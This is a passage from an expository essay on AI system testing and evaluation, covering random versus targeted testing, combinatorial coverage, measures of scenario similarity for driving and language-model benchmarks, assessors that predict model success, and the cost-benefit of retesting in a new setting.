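The even spread does better than random tests when the faulty logical scenario makes up much less than 1/n of real use (1% in this example), and worse when it makes up much more. The choice matters more for the common fault in this example, where random tests lower the expected failure rate by 32 more failures per 10,000 scenarios than the even spread does. For the rare fault, the even spread's advantage is 1.4 per 10,000.

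If a team has a good idea of where the fault lies, and is right, it could get better results than both columns of the table by concentrating its tests there. Zhao and colleagues also consider a fault that can appear in any logical scenario. In that case, chosen tests do better only if each is more likely than a random test to reveal the fault. For example, if the car's real trouble is with left turns in sunshine, a team that runs hundreds of tests on foggy nights may do worse than one that tests at random.

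The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that there is only one fault and that the repair always works and never creates another. These simplifications barely affect the claim that neither approach always wins, since one example of each approach winning is enough to establish it. But a team can't use the formulas to plan its next week of work, especially since it doesn't know q or d.

The two approaches also answer different questions. A count of failures among deliberately difficult scenarios is not an estimate of how often the system will fail in use. Say that half of a car's test scenarios involve pedestrians at night, and that it fails in 5% of those and 0.1% of the others. It has failed in 2.55% of its tests. If pedestrians at night make up 1% of real scenarios, reweighting as in the fog example gives a failure rate in use of

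0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.149%

which is about seventeen times lower. If testers picked the hardest night scenarios, even that is too high. The weights may also be out of date, because the profile changes with new roads and roadworks.

So it usually makes sense to look for failures while developers can still fix them, then estimate the finished version's failure rate with a random sample from the profile. Zhao and colleagues pair the approaches with these purposes in much the same way, but add that each approach can sometimes serve the other purpose. How low the estimate has to be before testing can stop is a separate decision.

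### Covering combinations

Failures often need more than one condition. In a Tesla crash that Song and colleagues mention, the driving system failed to detect a truck against a bright sky, but it might have detected one against dark trees. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) use a camera's failure to recognise a white truck to illustrate how several conditions can combine in an accident. They add that the usual tests for critical software, which check that every path through the code has run, don't suit neural networks, whose behaviour depends on the input.

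Combinatorial testing is a way to cover combinations of inputs without running them all. Take five factors with two values each, which give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each pair of factors has four combinations of values, which makes 40 pairs of values. These six tests include all 40:

| Test | Time | Weather | Road | Edge | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
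| 1 | day | dry | straight | kerb | sparse |
| 2 | night | rain | bend | no kerb | heavy |
| 3 | night | rain | bend | kerb | sparse |
| 4 | night | dry | straight | no kerb | heavy |
| 5 | day | rain | straight | no kerb | sparse |
| 6 | day | dry | bend | kerb | heavy |

For example, the six tests include every combination of weather and edge: rain without a kerb in tests 2 and 5, rain with a kerb in test 3, dry weather without a kerb in test 4, and dry weather with a kerb in tests 1 and 6. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of factors. Six tests are enough even for ten two-valued factors, which have 1,024 combinations.

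Engineers settle for pairs because most failures in ordinary software come from interactions between only a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes. But a few can mean three, and none of the six tests has rain at night on a straight road, so they would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines coverage as the proportion of valid, meaning possible, combinations that the tests include. The six tests include 56 of the 80 possible triples of values, so their three-way coverage is 70%. Testers can calculate coverage for any existing set of tests, even one that wasn't designed around combinations.

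Testing each combination of conditions once is a weaker guarantee for a neural network than for ordinary software. If rain and darkness together always trigger a fault in a program, it will fail the first time a tester combines them. But a vision system that is right on 60% of foggy images will probably pass a test that uses a single foggy image. Testers therefore need many images for each combination, which offsets a good part of the reduction in the number of tests. Critics have also objected that most possible combinations of inputs to a machine-learning system would never occur naturally.

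Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), got round that objection by comparing two sets of data with each other instead of with everything possible. Applied to tests and a target setting, their measure is

difference = (combinations in the target but not in the tests) / (combinations in the target)

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that 0 on the scale means one set contains every combination in the other, and 1 means it contains none of them.

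Suppose engineers tested a car on a dry day, a dry night and a rainy day, always on roads with kerbs. In the target setting, it will drive on dry days with a kerb and on rainy days without one. The target contains six pairs of values, and two of them, day without a kerb and rain without a kerb, are missing from the tests. The difference is 2/6, or 0.33. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the number because it shows the engineers what to test next, and one run on a rainy day without a kerb would cover both pairs.

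If nobody had recorded whether the roads had kerbs, the measure would compare only the time and the weather. The tests include both a dry day and a rainy day, so the difference would fall to 0, even though the car could still drive off the cliff. The measure also gives a pair the same weight whether it occurs in the target once a year or every day.

There is still little evidence that combinatorial coverage helps. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reports a finding by Lanus and colleagues that data sets with greater coverage produced better models, but that is not quite the same as predicting whether a test result will carry over. NIST (2021) introduced its software for computing differences in coverage as research tools, and left later work to establish which of them are useful in assurance. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) describe more applications in *Leveraging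 Combinatorial Coverage in the Machine Learning Product Lifecycle*, an overview by much of the same group, but still refer to the method's "potential".

### Asking the people who do the work

A bank testing a language-model assistant has no obvious list of factors like rain and kerbs, so it can start by asking its staff what they would use the assistant for. Choong, Greene and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University turned this into a repeatable process in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026).

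Seventeen experts from the US financial sector, some from the country's five largest financial institutions, were given a worksheet and discussed it in small groups. Its six parts cover the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of performance. The users include people who never use the system themselves but are affected by it. If a loan officer uses the system, for example, loan applicants are its indirect users. The discussions produced six use cases: cyber defence, software development, bringing together evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos and supporting call-centre staff.

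The researchers then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand each use into detailed scenarios in three stages:

1. It wrote a title and a one-sentence description for each scenario.
2. It added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures.
3. It wrote a story of somebody using the system, and an objective for red teamers, the people who try to make it fail.

The researchers reviewed the model's output and adjusted their instructions at every stage. Reviewing early matters most, because an unrealistic title would otherwise become a full, unrealistic scenario. Two members of the team checked all the scenarios. They ended up with 107 scenarios, including monitoring cryptocurrency transactions and preparing for a regulator's examination.

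Starting with people who do the work probably makes the scenarios more realistic than a benchmark writer could manage alone. But the experts described their "top" uses, which seemed to mean those with the greatest potential for the organisation, and the researchers generated roughly the same number of scenarios for each. The 107 scenarios are therefore not a sample from an operational profile. If a bank's staff ask a thousand call-centre questions for every credit memo they write, an average score over the 107 would be a poor guide to how the assistant performs on a normal day. All six uses are also internal to the firm, so the scenarios leave out cases such as a customer disputing a bill.

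The scenarios are also less specific than they may look. In driving terms, a story about an analyst using an assistant is closer to a functional scenario than to a concrete one. Someone still has to choose the wording of the request, the documents and the tools, and any of these might change the result. Reviewers can also remove an unrealistic scenario much more easily than they can notice one that the language model never wrote.

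Choosing an outcome to measure can be just as hard. Banks file reports of suspicious activity so that the authorities can catch criminals, but Choong and colleagues point out that it is hard to link those reports to what law enforcement later achieves. A tester may have to measure something easier to observe, such as whether the report is complete, and hope that complete reports are also more useful to law enforcement.

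Suppose one bank tests an assistant on credit memos for small businesses and another tests a rival assistant on memos for large companies. Choong and colleagues call it "an open research question" how similar two scenarios must be for a comparison of the results to be valid. Their worksheet does not answer that question, but if both banks fill it in, they can at least see where their scenarios differ, which is roughly what Goodman's argument implies they should do.

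### Has robotics improved?

Robotics researchers complained about their own choice of test settings well before language models became popular. In their 2017 survey, Amigoni and colleagues found that test settings represented other places poorly, and they proposed ways to overcome this.

In *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics*, Amigoni and Schiaffonati reviewed 11 papers that had won awards for cognitive robotics at two large conferences between 2010 and 2015. Some of the experiments only showed that a robot could do a task, while others measured something like speed or error, or compared systems. They cite an earlier analysis that found few robotics experiments came close to controlled ones, in which researchers systematically vary the conditions to find out which of them matter. They also observe that the people who test a robot have usually built it, and builders may not be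 the best people to think of a room in which their robot would fail.

One remedy is to use more varied rooms, which is easy in simulation. Some roboticists have written software that generates simulated interiors from models of real buildings, so the layouts are less arbitrary than random ones.

In physical tests, the largest projects have become more ambitious. Whether the typical paper has improved is harder to say, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 survey. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it has. The paper studies programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and it says most earlier studies of them compared a limited number of methods on only a few tasks. Its own researchers ran 100 tasks on each of three kinds of robot.

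*RoboArena* (2025) spreads testing over a network of evaluators, who compare robot policies two at a time. An earlier benchmark also combined results from several institutions, but the policy had to be retrained for each new institution and task, so the benchmark covered few environments. Newer policies can work in a new place without retraining, so it is practical to test the same policy in many places.

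Other recent work still takes place in laboratory-like conditions. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compared five policies with little human help, on tabletops and in room-sized scenes with five to seven objects each. Acrylic barriers kept the objects within the robot's reach. The background above the cubicle dividers could change, and the researchers treated this as a stand-in for the variety of real places. It is a small part of that variety, since a kitchen differs from an office in much more than the view over a partition.

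Better statistics can't make up for a narrow choice of settings. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) treats a robot test as an estimate of performance over a distribution of environments, and explains that its method remains valid if researchers use the same environment every time. The estimate then applies only to that environment.

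## Can the similarity of scenarios be measured?

Choong and colleagues left open how similar two scenarios must be before anyone can compare their results. A numerical measure of similarity and an agreed cut-off would help. Researchers have proposed many such measures, calculated from single scenarios, from whole mixes of scenarios, or from the scores that systems achieve.

### Comparing one driving scenario with another

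The simplest measure puts the numbers that define each scenario, such as speeds and starting positions, on a common scale and calculates the distance between the two sets. Suppose a car will reach a junction in four seconds. In one scenario a van approaches from the right at 5 metres per second from 20 metres away, and in another it approaches at 10 metres per second from 40 metres away. The measure counts these scenarios as different because the van's speed and starting distance are doubled, even though in both the van arrives after four seconds and meets the car at the same angle.

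Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, warn that scenarios can look varied in their parameters and still be alike at the most dangerous moment. They therefore compare scenarios at the moment when the two vehicles are closest, using only two angles. One, θ, is the difference between the directions in which the vehicles are heading. The other, φ, is the direction of the other vehicle as seen from the car. The distance between two scenarios is

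√(w₁ × Δθ² + w₂ × Δφ²)

where Δθ and Δφ are the differences in those angles between the scenarios, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. With both weights set to 1, the two van scenarios are 0° apart, and each is 90° from a head-on collision.

Javanmardi and colleagues use this distance to collect a varied set of dangerous scenarios. Their program groups scenarios that lie within half a threshold of a more dangerous one, and keeps the most dangerous of each group. The user picks the threshold and the weights. For example, w₁ might be lower on a motorway, because differences in heading matter less. Two engineers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of scenarios, even if both calculate correctly. The angles also leave out speed, so the two vans count as identical even though one is going twice as fast. Because the closest moment depends on how the car drives, an engineer has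 to run both scenarios before comparing them.

Harder and Behl (2025), in *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)*, let recorded driving determine most of the cut-offs. Their method takes a vehicle's speed, its acceleration and how fast it is turning, and converts its path into a short description in words:

1. It labels each moment as a left turn, a right turn or straight, and as accelerating, decelerating or keeping speed.
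2. It marks any vehicle slower than 0.1 metres per second as stopped, and smooths out labels that last for only a few frames.
3. It relabels a turn as a merge, such as a lane change, if a turn the other way begins within four seconds of its end.
4. It grades turns as gradual, medium or aggressive, and speeds as slow, medium or fast.

The result might be "gradual left turn, then straight, at medium speed". Two paths count as similar if their descriptions are identical.

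Each grade needs a cut-off. Harder and Behl chose the 0.1 metres per second and the four seconds by hand. For the rest, they divided the recorded values into bands and calculated μ, the average difference between two values in the same band, for every band. A program then moved the cut-offs to make these averages as equal as possible, by minimising

J = Σ (μᵢ − μⱼ)²

over all pairs of bands. They used 25,889 paths recorded by Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. The boundaries between slow, medium and fast came out at about 10.2 and 24.4 metres per second.

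These cut-offs depend only on how the recorded speeds are spread, so they may not match anything that matters for safety. Cars at 11 and 24 metres per second both count as medium, but with the brakes from the earlier example, the first would stop in under 8 metres and the second in 36. Cars at 10.1 and 10.3 metres per second get different labels, even though they would stop in almost the same distance.

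To evaluate the method, Harder and Behl compared it with two common measures that calculate the distance between two paths point by point. For each path, they found the nearest neighbour under each older measure and checked whether the two paths had the same description. The descriptions differed for 31% of paths with average displacement error, which compares positions at matching times, and for 24% with dynamic time warping, which can stretch one path in time to fit the other. Harder and Behl count these as misses by the older measures, but no human had labelled which paths were alike, so the percentages show only how often the methods give different results. The descriptions also cover one vehicle at a time and leave out the road and everyone else on it, so a car braking for a child can have the same description as a car braking for a red light.

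### Letting a network choose the features

Engineers can also let a neural network choose the features. The network turns each scenario into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings measures how similar the scenarios are. *Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) does this for diagrams of who is where on the road and how they relate. Scenarios that depict the same real situation are meant to end up close together, even when their descriptions differ in form. Engineers could then sort a huge collection into groups and test a few scenarios from each.

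An embedding can capture similarities well even when they have no bearing on the test result. According to *RealDrive* (2025), earlier work on driving concentrated on how road users interact and neglected what matters for the car's own decision. *RealDrive* therefore takes its embeddings from a network that plans the car's path. This is close to what Porter and colleagues wanted from a decision model, since features that change the plan should also change the embedding. But the planning network needs to rely on the same features as the car under test. If the network finds the road's edge by the kerb and the car finds it by the painted line, a distance calculated from the network's embeddings is a poor guide to how the car will behave.

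Some of these methods avoid choosing a threshold by returning the few closest cases from a collection. *RealDrive* does this, and *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) compares each stretch of simulated traffic with the most similar recorded stretches. This is convenient, but the closest cases may not be very similar. If someone looks up a sandstorm in a collection recorded in fine weather, the program will return the fine-weather scenes closest to it, and someone still has to decide whether they are close enough.

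### Comparing questions by what they demand

Questions put to a language model have no speeds or angles to compare. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) gives a reason not to compare them by subject either, though that would be simple. Models' success varied a great deal depending on which fact they predicted about the cases in a dataset, and doing well on some facts often did not carry over to another. For example, a model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey might be bad at predicting who rents their home from the same survey.

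Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and how unusual the question is. A language model reads the instructions for each scale and assigns the levels. In one puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader must say where Sally will look. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The researchers used this method to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

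Two questions are alike on this approach if they have similar levels on all the scales. Zhou and colleagues don't set a cut-off for how far apart two questions may be. They set a threshold for each model on each scale:

1. The model answers all the questions.
2. For each level of a scale, the researchers keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that a failure is less likely to come from something else.
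3. They calculate the share of right answers at each level and fit a falling curve to the results.
4. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose there were only four scales, and a model had abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2. It would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale is well above the model's ability.

The 50% threshold is a convention, and a model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the questions at that level right. A bank that needs an assistant to be right 95% of the time has to limit it to easier questions. That limit will be just below the published ability if the curve is steep, but may be far lower if the curve is shallow, as Zhou and colleagues found for knowledge of the social sciences. The scales also group together details that can affect performance. Two questions on the tax law of different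 countries may well get the same levels, although a model could know one country's law much better.

### Comparing whole mixes

A tester who has many scenarios from both settings can compare how often each kind occurs. The most common measure is the total variation distance. If a share pₖ of the tests and a share qₖ of the target scenarios fall into category k, the distance is

D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

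It is 0 if the two mixes are the same and 1 if they have no category in common. Between the first town's 90/10 mix of clear and foggy images and the second town's 50/50 mix, the distance is

½ × (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

This is also the largest difference in share for any category or group of categories. It accounts for how common each kind of scenario is, unlike the combinatorial measure in the previous section.

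The distance can limit how much the failure rate changes. To turn the first town's mix into the second's, one would replace 40 of every 100 images, swapping clear ones for foggy ones. Each swap can add at most one failure, so the failure rate can rise by at most 40 percentage points. The engineers can do better than that because they know that the system fails on 5% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones. Each swap then adds 0.35 failures on average, and the rise is

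0.4 × 35 = 14 points

which takes the failure rate from 8.5% to the 22.5% that reweighting gave earlier.

Both limits assume that the system fails equally often within each category in both towns. Write rₖ for its failure rate on category k in the tests and rₖ\* for the rate in the target. The change in the overall failure rate is

Σ (qₖ − pₖ) × rₖ + Σ qₖ × (rₖ\* − rₖ)

The total variation distance limits only the first sum. If the fog is the thick sea mist from the earlier example, in which the system fails 60% of the time, the second sum adds 0.5 × 20, or 10 points, to the 14 that the engineers calculated. A third town might have the same mix as the first, so that the distance is 0. But if salt on the lenses raises the failure rate in clear weather to 20%, and the fog there is also thick mist, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%, or 24%, instead of 8.5%.

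Finer categories would reveal some of this, and they also change the distance. Say that all the fog in the first town is haze and all the fog in the second is mist. With three categories instead of two, the distance rises from 0.4 to

½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5

Splitting a category can raise the distance between two towns but never lower it. Any two towns are at distance 0 if all images share one category, and at distance 1 if every image has its own. The distance is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of categories, and the list has to separate scenarios that the system handles differently.

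Comparing one factor at a time is also risky. Two places could each have half of their driving in fog and half at night, but with fog only at night in one and only by day in the other. The shares of fog and of night would match perfectly, but the two places would have no combination of weather and time in common, so the distance between their full mixes would be 1.

### When nobody knows the real mix

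So far we have treated the second town's 50% fog figure as known. In practice, engineers estimate such figures from limited records, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting representativeness as a range.

Their method starts from a prior guess, y, at the share of each category, and gives the guess a strength, n₀, which is the number of observations it is worth. If a category then turns up k times in n real observations, the new estimate of its share is

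(n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n)

Since it is hard to defend one exact strength, they use a range of strengths and calculate the distance at both ends.

Suppose the engineers expected fog on 30% of days in the second town and then had 40 days of records, 20 of them foggy. If their guess counts as 5 days of records, the estimated share of foggy days is 21.5/45, or 48%. If it counts as 20 days, the estimate is 26/60, or 43%. The distance from the first town's 10% is between 0.33 and 0.38. With 400 days of records and the same proportion of fog, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.40.

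This range shows how much the answer depends on trust in the prior guess, but not how much it depends on chance variation in the records. A sample of 40 days has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, which is much wider than the five-point range. Fog also tends to come in spells, so 40 consecutive days provide less information than 40 days spread further apart. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that observations are independent and list this assumption as something to improve.

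Their worked example has five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with two values each, which makes 32 categories. They generated 1,600 test scenarios and gave hard conditions extra weight, for instance 1.4 times the normal weight for bad weather. With a prior strength of 10, the distance between the tests and the estimated real mix was 0.0023. For strengths between 5 and 20, it ranged from 0.0011 to 0.0045. They conclude that the tests are highly representative.

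That is surprisingly close for a set of tests with so much extra bad weather. In the paper's figures, bad weather makes up 30% of the assumed real mix, but the extra weight raises it to about 38% of the tests. That difference alone would require a distance of at least 0.08. Most likely, the reported distance is smaller because the example also uses the 1,600 test scenarios as its real-world observations. The distance grows almost exactly in step with the weight of the prior guess, as it would if the guess were the only source of difference between the two mixes. The example therefore demonstrates the calculation, but is not evidence that tests stay representative after deliberate oversampling. The paper notes that test scenarios and estimates of the real mix often come from the same limited data, which can hide gaps that both share.

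The comparison also covers only conditions inside the design domain. Tests of the dry-motorway system could therefore get a perfect score of 0 even if its owners use it in the rain.

### Judging tests by who does well on them

Another approach compares systems' results rather than descriptions of the scenarios. If the systems that do well on one test also do well on another, the tests are alike in whatever affects those systems' performance. The rebuilt ImageNet test would count as very similar to the original, because the models kept their ranking even though their accuracy fell. This kind of similarity may therefore be enough for choosing between systems but not for predicting how often one will fail.

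Pereyda and Holder (2020), in *Measuring the Relative Similarity and Difficulty Between AI Benchmark Problems*, tried a version that needs only one kind of system. In earlier work they had trained a system on one test and scored it on the other, but the results could be unreliable when the tests were very different. They now trained the same neural network separately on an easier test A, on a harder test B, and on a half-and-half mixture of the two. With V for the accuracy on each, their similarity score is

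S = (|V_A − V_AB| − |V_B − V_AB|) / |V_A − V_B|

The score is 0 if accuracy on the mixture is halfway between the accuracies on the two separate tests, and 1 if it falls to the accuracy on the harder one. Two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, scored 0.65, while handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 scored 0.17. The researchers had expected the digits to be most similar to a set of clothing pictures, but that pair scored 0.22, lower than the 0.29 for the digits and CIFAR-10. It is hard to tell whether this reflects a real similarity that people overlook or a quirk of the measure, especially with results from one network design.

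Similarity of this kind also depends on which systems are tested. Suppose ten self-driving cars run the same software and differ only in camera quality. The cars with the best cameras will rank highest on both dry and wet roads, so the two tests look similar. Adding an eleventh car that follows the painted lines could make the tests look less similar, because it may rank first on dry roads and last on wet ones, where reflections hide the paint. Detecting this difference requires scores from both settings, and there are usually none from the target setting before deployment.

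### Predicting success on a new question

In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed using the results of past tests to train a second model, called an assessor. The assessor receives descriptions of an AI system and a new problem, and estimates how well the system will do on that problem. The three researchers suggested that every deployed system should come with its own assessor.

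Zhou and colleagues built assessors for 15 language models and checked them on three kinds of question: new questions from familiar tasks, tasks that the assessor had never seen, and whole benchmarks that it had never seen. They scored them by AUROC. This is the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. One assessor used the demand levels, another used embeddings of the words in the question, and the third was a language model trained further on the text of the questions and the results. Their average scores were:

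| What the assessor used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the approaches score about the same. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing on average. They scored only 0.40 for GPT-4o, which means the assessor tended to rate the questions GPT-4o got wrong as safer than the ones it got right. The demand levels did best on new benchmarks, though they did less well for models that reason at length before answering. For one of these models, OpenAI's o1, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

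These figures are from the March 2025 preprint. A later summary, Microsoft's *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks. AUROC is also a different measure from accuracy. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so an assessor that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate but had an AUROC of 0.5.

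Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in their data, which came from only 63 tasks. They expect that covering more of the possible combinations of demands would remove most of the decline. If they are right, an assessor has the same weakness as the system it assesses. *Beyond the high score* (2025) makes the related point that what simple assessors learn depends on the mix of tasks in the test data.

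Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, describe a more recent attempt, made for a competition to predict AI systems' answers on hidden benchmarks. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the name of a system, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked what share of the benchmark it would get right. Their predictor first moves this estimate, q, a quarter of the way towards one half, then counts it as four answers. After n graded answers, k of them correct, the prediction is

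(k + 4 × m) / (n + 4), where m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5)

If the estimate is 90%, m is 0.8. If the system then gets three of its first six questions right, the prediction falls to (3 + 3.2)/10, or 62%.

The competition used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. Always predicting 50% gives 0.250. In trial runs on hidden benchmarks, the predictor scored 0.199 before it had received any graded answers. Most of this improvement probably came from knowing how strong each system was. On four of five large benchmarks, the language model's estimates of system strength explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, while its ratings of the questions explained 7% to 42% of the differences in difficulty. A company that has already chosen its system wants to know which scenarios will go wrong, so it mostly needs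 good estimates of difficulty.

The estimates were also weaker on new material. For benchmarks released after Opus's training data ended, Opus put pairs of systems in the right order only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that always prefers the newer system, and that gap could easily be chance. A few real results helped more than the estimates did. In simulations, after about seven graded answers, it hardly mattered whether the predictor had started from Claude's estimate, 50%, or even the system's true accuracy.

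### Why a small distance is not enough

In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that shows what a distance between settings can and cannot guarantee. For a system h, leaving out the uncertainty from limited samples, it is

error in target ≤ error in tests + d + λ

Here d is a distance between the two settings. Any two rules that the developers' method could have produced will disagree at some rate in the tests and at some rate in the target, and d is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of test error and target error that any single rule can achieve.

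The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h\*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most d more often than in the tests, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the target is therefore at most its error in the tests, plus d, plus the errors of h\* in the tests and in the target, which add up to λ.

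Suppose that 5% of the roads in the target end at a cliff. One rule looks for a rise in the ground and another looks for where the surface stops. They always agree in the tests but disagree on 5% of the target roads, so d is at least 0.05. Engineers could discover this from photographs of the target roads without anyone marking the true edge, because d depends only on the rules' outputs. With a large neural network, they can't check every possible pair of rules, so they would have to estimate d from the photographs. λ is 0 because the rule that looks for the end of the surface is right everywhere.

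A distance calculated from the inputs alone cannot detect a change in the right answers. Suppose a bank's assistant flags transactions that staff must report, and the bank wants to use it in a second country with exactly the same mix of transactions. The reporting limit is lower there, so 20% of transactions need a report only in the second country. Because the mix of transactions is the same, d is 0. But any single rule is wrong about that 20% in one country or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. An assistant that made no mistakes in the first country would be wrong about a fifth of all transactions in the second.

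The bank can't find λ from the transactions alone, because λ depends on the correct answers in the second country. Sometimes people can argue that λ must be small. For example, a careful human driver finds the edge of the road both in towns and on clifftops, so a good rule for both exists, though the developers' network may not be able to learn it. Otherwise, someone has to label examples from the target. But once the bank has labelled a few hundred transactions, it can count the assistant's mistakes on them instead of estimating them from similarity, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

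## What happens when similarity is judged wrongly?

A bank that has no labelled transactions from a second country may still have to decide whether to use its assistant there. If it bases that decision on how similar the two settings are, it can make two kinds of mistake.

A false match is the error of treating two scenarios as similar when they differ in a way that changes the result. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe two puzzles in which Alice, Bob and Claire swap positions during a football match and the reader has to work out where one of them ends up. The puzzles differ in little more than the names of the positions. People who saw a language model solve the first became more confident that it would solve the second. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved the first but got the second wrong.

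A false mismatch is treating two scenarios as different when the result would have carried over. For example, the vision system from the earlier examples might be used in a third town, where the houses are red brick instead of concrete. The wall material doesn't affect the system's performance, but the town council insists on repeating the whole test. The second test takes three months and gives the same result, 91.5%.

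A false match usually harms users and bystanders, such as the passengers of a car that drives off a cliff and anyone standing below. A false mismatch harms whoever pays for the needless test and people who go without a useful system. In the red-brick town, these include any pedestrians hit during the three months whom the system would have spotted. Nobody can identify them afterwards, so the council is unlikely to hear complaints from them.

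These consequences are reversed if the system failed its original test. A company that wrongly expects the failure to recur everywhere gives up a system that would have worked, and a company that wrongly dismisses the failure as peculiar to the test puts its users at risk.

### When is another test worth the money?

Let q be the chance that the new setting differs from the tested one in a way that matters, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of a new test that would reveal the difference. Skipping the test costs q × L on average, and running it costs C whatever it finds. It is therefore worth skipping only if

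q × L < C, which means q < C / L

If the test costs $50,000 and an undetected difference would cause losses of $10 million, the threshold is

50,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.5%

If the probability q that something important has changed between the settings is 0.3%, the expected loss is $30,000 and the $50,000 test is not worth its price. If q is 2%, the expected loss is $200,000, four times the price of the test. Many people would call two settings similar enough if they were 98% sure that nothing important had changed, but in this case the test is still worth its price.

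The rule assumes that the test always reveals the difference and that the company then avoids the whole loss. A test that catches only half of such differences prevents half as much loss, so the threshold doubles to 1%. C should also include whatever people lose by waiting. If three months without the system cost the town's residents $150,000 in accidents, C is $200,000 and the threshold is 2%.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would pay only $1 million of the $10 million, and injured people and their insurers the rest, the company's own threshold is 5%. For any q between 0.5% and 5%, the company would save money by skipping a test that is worth running when everyone's losses are counted, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company alone.

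### When nobody can estimate q

The threshold depends only on C and L, so a team can start by working out what evidence would show that q is below it. If a developer had moved similar systems to n new settings without encountering a harmful difference, it could be 95% confident that q was below roughly 3/n. Showing that q is below 0.5% would therefore take about 600 such moves, and few developers have a record like that. The record would also be relevant only if the next setting resembled the previous 600, which is the circularity that Spelda and Stritecky pointed out.

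A team often doesn't need an exact figure for q. Porter and colleagues advise analysts who don't know how common something is to repeat their calculation across a range of possibilities, and the same approach works here. If the team thinks q is between 1% and 20%, the $50,000 test is worth running at either end. If an assistant only suggests titles for internal memos, a new test may cost more than any loss it could prevent, in which case the team should skip it whatever q is. The decision is difficult when the plausible range includes the threshold. When a failure could kill someone, the threshold is usually so low that a team would struggle to argue that q is below it, so testing is the sensible default.

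A team can also reduce L. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues suggest a method modelled on how hospitals train junior doctors. Developers train the system in all its skills, but testers certify only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While the system uses that skill, it records what it would have done if allowed to use the riskier ones. Testers use these records to decide when to permit more skills and reduce supervision.

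If supervision cuts the possible loss from $10 million to $500,000, the threshold for the $50,000 test rises from 0.5% to 10%. The records also come from the target setting, so it matters less whether that setting is similar to another one. But supervision also costs money, and it reduces the loss only if the supervisor can step in quickly enough.

### How much evidence is enough?

Under this rule, the evidence needed before skipping a test depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the same claim about science in general in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. People should want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal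 amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, uses the example of studies that give animals dioxin, a pollutant, to find out whether it causes cancer. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers can reduce both errors only by using a better test, such as one with more animals.

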